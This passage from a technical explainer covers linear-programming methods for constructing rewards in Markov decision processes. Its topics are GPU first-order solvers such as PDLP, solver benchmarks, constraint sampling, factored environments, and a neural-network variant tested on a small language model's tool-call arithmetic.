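First-order methods avoid factorisation. The best known is PDLP, which uses an algorithm called primal-dual hybrid gradient. It keeps a multiplier for every row and repeats two steps:

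1. Move all the unknowns slightly in the direction that improves the objective, taking account of the multipliers, and cut off any value that exceeds its bounds.
2. Raise the multiplier of each violated row, and lower the multipliers of rows with room to spare, but never below 0.

According to *Parameter Tuning with Generalization Guarantees for GPU-Accelerated Linear Programming* (2026), this converges if the step size is at most 1 divided by the norm of the coefficient matrix, which measures how much the matrix can stretch a vector.

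*cuPDLP.jl* (2023) explains that the main work in each round is multiplying the coefficient matrix by a vector. Graphics processors (GPUs) do this well. Two such multiplications take about 5 × 10⁵ steps for the program with value variables and 6 × 10⁸ for the list of neighbours. But the program with value variables may need more rounds because it is sparse, and each round passes information only between states that appear in the same row. A reward 200 transitions away therefore takes on the order of a hundred rounds to affect the value of the start state.

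Simplex is a poor match for GPUs, which have thousands of cores that work best when they all carry out the same instruction (Pacaud, 2026, *Solving large-scale LPs on modern GPUs*). *HiPDLP* (Zhou, 2026) calls the simplex method inherently sequential and lists a problem with 1.1 billion variables on which Gurobi ran out of memory. An environment with 100 million states, 4 actions and three successors per action would give a program with 500 million unknowns and roughly 2 × 10⁹ non-zero entries, or about 24 gigabytes. First-order solvers are designed for programs of this size, and *D-PDLP* (2026) spreads the work over several GPUs.

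The usual objection to first-order methods is that they are slow to reach high accuracy. Touretzky, Luce and Torres Sanchez explain on Gurobi's website that once a barrier method is close to the solution, the number of correct digits roughly doubles in each iteration, whereas a first-order method at best gains digits at a steady rate. *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* (2025) reports strong results despite this reputation, and *cuPDLPx* (2025) mentions a competing solver, HPR-LP, that does particularly well at high accuracy. Reward construction with a margin in each state often doesn't need many digits. With γ = 0.99, even τ = 10⁻⁴ is good enough for any δ above 0.02, though with γ = 0.9999 the same τ requires a δ above 2.

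Sul, Oshin and Theodorou (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning to Accelerate Primal-Dual Hybrid Gradient for Linear Programming*, sped up one of these solvers by training a program to adjust its step sizes and restarts as it runs. On six families of linear programs, this cut the number of rounds by factors of 1.9 to 5.6, and the solver ran up to 16 times faster than another first-order solver, MPAX. It also handled transport problems with 10.24 million variables after training only on much smaller ones.

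### Measurements on Markov decision processes

There seems to be no public benchmark of reward-construction programs, though individual papers, such as the one by Zhu and colleagues, report a few timings. The best recent evidence comes from planning, where the reward is known. Hartmanns and colleagues ran ten linear programming solvers on their 80 benchmarks, giving each run four processor cores and 15 minutes. Each benchmark involves computing either the best probability of reaching a goal or the best expected total reward, without discounting. The table shows some of the results, with value iteration for comparison.

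| Method | Correct | Wrong | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value iteration | 74 | 5 | 1 |
| Gurobi | 47 | 1 | 32 |
| COPT | 44 | 1 | 35 |
| HiGHS | 38 | 1 | 41 |
| Mosek | 32 | 0 | 48 |
| SoPlex, exact arithmetic | 10 | 0 | 70 |
| Z3, exact arithmetic | 1 | 0 | 79 |

Linear programming was almost always slower than the alternatives, even though it is the only method with a polynomial running-time guarantee in this setting. Value iteration gave wrong answers because of a simple stopping rule, and variants with a sound rule made no errors in the same software. Hartmanns and colleagues recommend such a variant as the default, as did the original 2023 guide, summarised in the University of Twente's *TACAS paper accepted (Arnd Hartmanns)*.

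Among Gurobi's algorithms, primal simplex solved 50 benchmarks, dual simplex 47 and the barrier method 42. Primal simplex solved the fewest in the 2023 guide, which used other benchmarks, so this ranking is weak evidence of how the algorithms would rank on new problems. With Gurobi's automatic setting, using 16 processor threads instead of four raised the number solved from 49 to 55.

Linear programs remain useful for constructing rewards because value iteration cannot solve for an unknown reward. But these results suggest using value or policy iteration wherever the reward is already fixed, as in the planning step of constraint generation. An older experiment by Syed and colleagues supports this. On their 256 × 256 grid, the apprenticeship-learning loop took 29,989 seconds with a linear program as the planner in every round, about 20 times as long as with policy iteration. Going from 128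 × 128 to 256 × 256 cells multiplied the running time of their single large linear program by about seven, well below the factor of 128 allowed by the typical worst-case bound they cite, which grows with the 3.5th power of the program's size.

### Sampling the constraints

An environment with a few dozen yes-or-no properties has too many states for any of these programs. Using a few features to determine the reward and a weighted sum of chosen functions to represent V keeps the number of unknowns small, but there is still one inequality per state-action pair. The simplest remedy is to draw some pairs at random and keep only their inequalities. De Farias and Van Roy analysed this in 2004 for planning with a known reward.

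*Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* (Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues, 2024) applies it to the search for a reward, expressed as a cost. States and actions are continuous, so there are infinitely many inequalities. The program minimises the largest violation and excludes constant costs by requiring the slacks to sum to 1 over the whole space.

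A general result about random constraints gives the sample size. Suppose the program has n unknowns. With probability at least 1 − q, the solution violates at most a share p of all the constraints if the number of samples is at least

> (2/p) log(1/q) + 2n + (2n/p) log(2/p).

With 13 unknowns and p = q = 0.01, about 14,700 samples are enough, regardless of the number of states. But in an environment with a billion state-action pairs, the remaining 1% is 10 million pairs, and one badly violated inequality can make another policy better than the target.

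Kamoutsi and colleagues also limit the size of the violations by assuming that costs and transition probabilities change gradually from one state to the next. An unsampled inequality then can't fail by much if the solution satisfies nearby ones. But the samples now have to cover the space of states and actions, so their number grows exponentially with its dimension. Ignoring logarithmic factors, halving the permitted error takes four times as many samples when states and actions have two dimensions in total, and about a million times as many when they have 20.

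The method gives up certainty and exact optimality. If every inequality holds to within ε, the target policy is within ε(2−γ)/(1−γ) of the best, or 101ε for γ = 0.99. The program also doesn't guarantee that the target policy beats every other policy by a margin, because the slacks only have to add up to 1 and can be 0 for many wrong actions.

Kamoutsi and colleagues tested the method on a control problem with one state variable and one action variable, using nine functions to represent the cost and three to represent V. Over 1,000 repetitions, the method usually needed far fewer samples than the theory requires. It needed many more when the program also had to estimate the transition probabilities from samples. They suggest that sampling where the expert goes might scale better, but leave this for future work.

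### Using the structure of the environment

A program can sometimes cover every state without sampling. *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* studies planning in factored environments, where a list of variables describes the state and each variable's next value depends on only a few others. If the reward and V are sums of terms that each involve a few variables, the difference between the two sides of every value inequality is also a sum of such terms.

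Suppose there are 100 on-off variables x₁ to x₁₀₀, and for a given action the program has to ensure that

> f₁(x₁,x₂) + f₂(x₂,x₃) + … + f₉₉(x₉₉,x₁₀₀) ≤ 0

in all 2¹⁰⁰ states. Each f depends linearly on the unknown weights of the reward and of V. Add an unknown u₁(x₂) for each value of x₂ and require u₁(x₂) ≥ f₁(x₁,x₂) for both values of x₁. Then require u₂(x₃) ≥ u₁(x₂) + f₂(x₂,x₃), and continue along the line. At the end, require u₉₉(x₁₀₀) ≤ 0. This takes 198 new unknowns and 398 inequalities instead of 1.3 × 10³⁰. Each u stands for the worst case over all the variables already processed, much as V(s) stands for the best that any rival can do from s.

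The saving depends on how the variables interact. If processing one variable links 30 others, the next step needs an unknown for each of their 2³⁰ combinations of values.

Since the inequalities hold in every state, V(start) is still an upper limit on what any policy can earn. If the target's start value is within g of V(start), the target is within g of the best. The designer needs the target's start value, which may have to be estimated by simulation, with some error. The method is incomplete because a reward may make the target optimal even though no V of the chosen form can prove it. The program then rejects that reward or reports a gap that doesn't exist.

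### Neural networks in place of tables

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* also describes a version of its program for environments where neither a table nor a short list of features is practical. One neural network computes the reward and another computes V. The training objective has three parts:

- It rewards a large lead of the average demonstrator over a baseline policy.
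- It penalises a gap between V(start) and a demonstrator's start value that exceeds the declared bound.
- It penalises violations of the value inequality, but only for state-action pairs in the recorded data.

Gradient descent then adjusts both networks. If the designer doesn't need an explicit reward, a single network can compute advantages instead, which takes less computation.

This version gives up the most guarantees. It replaces the constraints with penalties, so the result may violate them. The objective is no longer convex in the networks' parameters, and the paper does not analyse whether training converges. Actions missing from the data have no value inequality, so the network may give them high rewards. When a state-action pair appears only once in the data, the single recorded outcome is used in place of the average over all possible next states.

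The paper tests the method on arithmetic problems with the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B. A correct response solves the problem through one to five calls to tools for adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing and raising to a power. Each of five demonstrators can use one tool correctly and makes dummy calls in place of the other four. The paper measures how often the trained model scores the correct response above a response with at most one wrong call.

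The new method's reward favored the correct response over the flawed one in 63.7% of comparisons with one demonstrator and 75.2% with all five, averaged over ten runs. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32.3% across the different numbers of demonstrators, below the 50% credited to a constant reward, because most of the recorded calls were wrong. The new method therefore combined partial skills that the older one could not. Even with five demonstrators, though, it fell well short of the 100% that a reward would score if it made the correct response the only optimal one.
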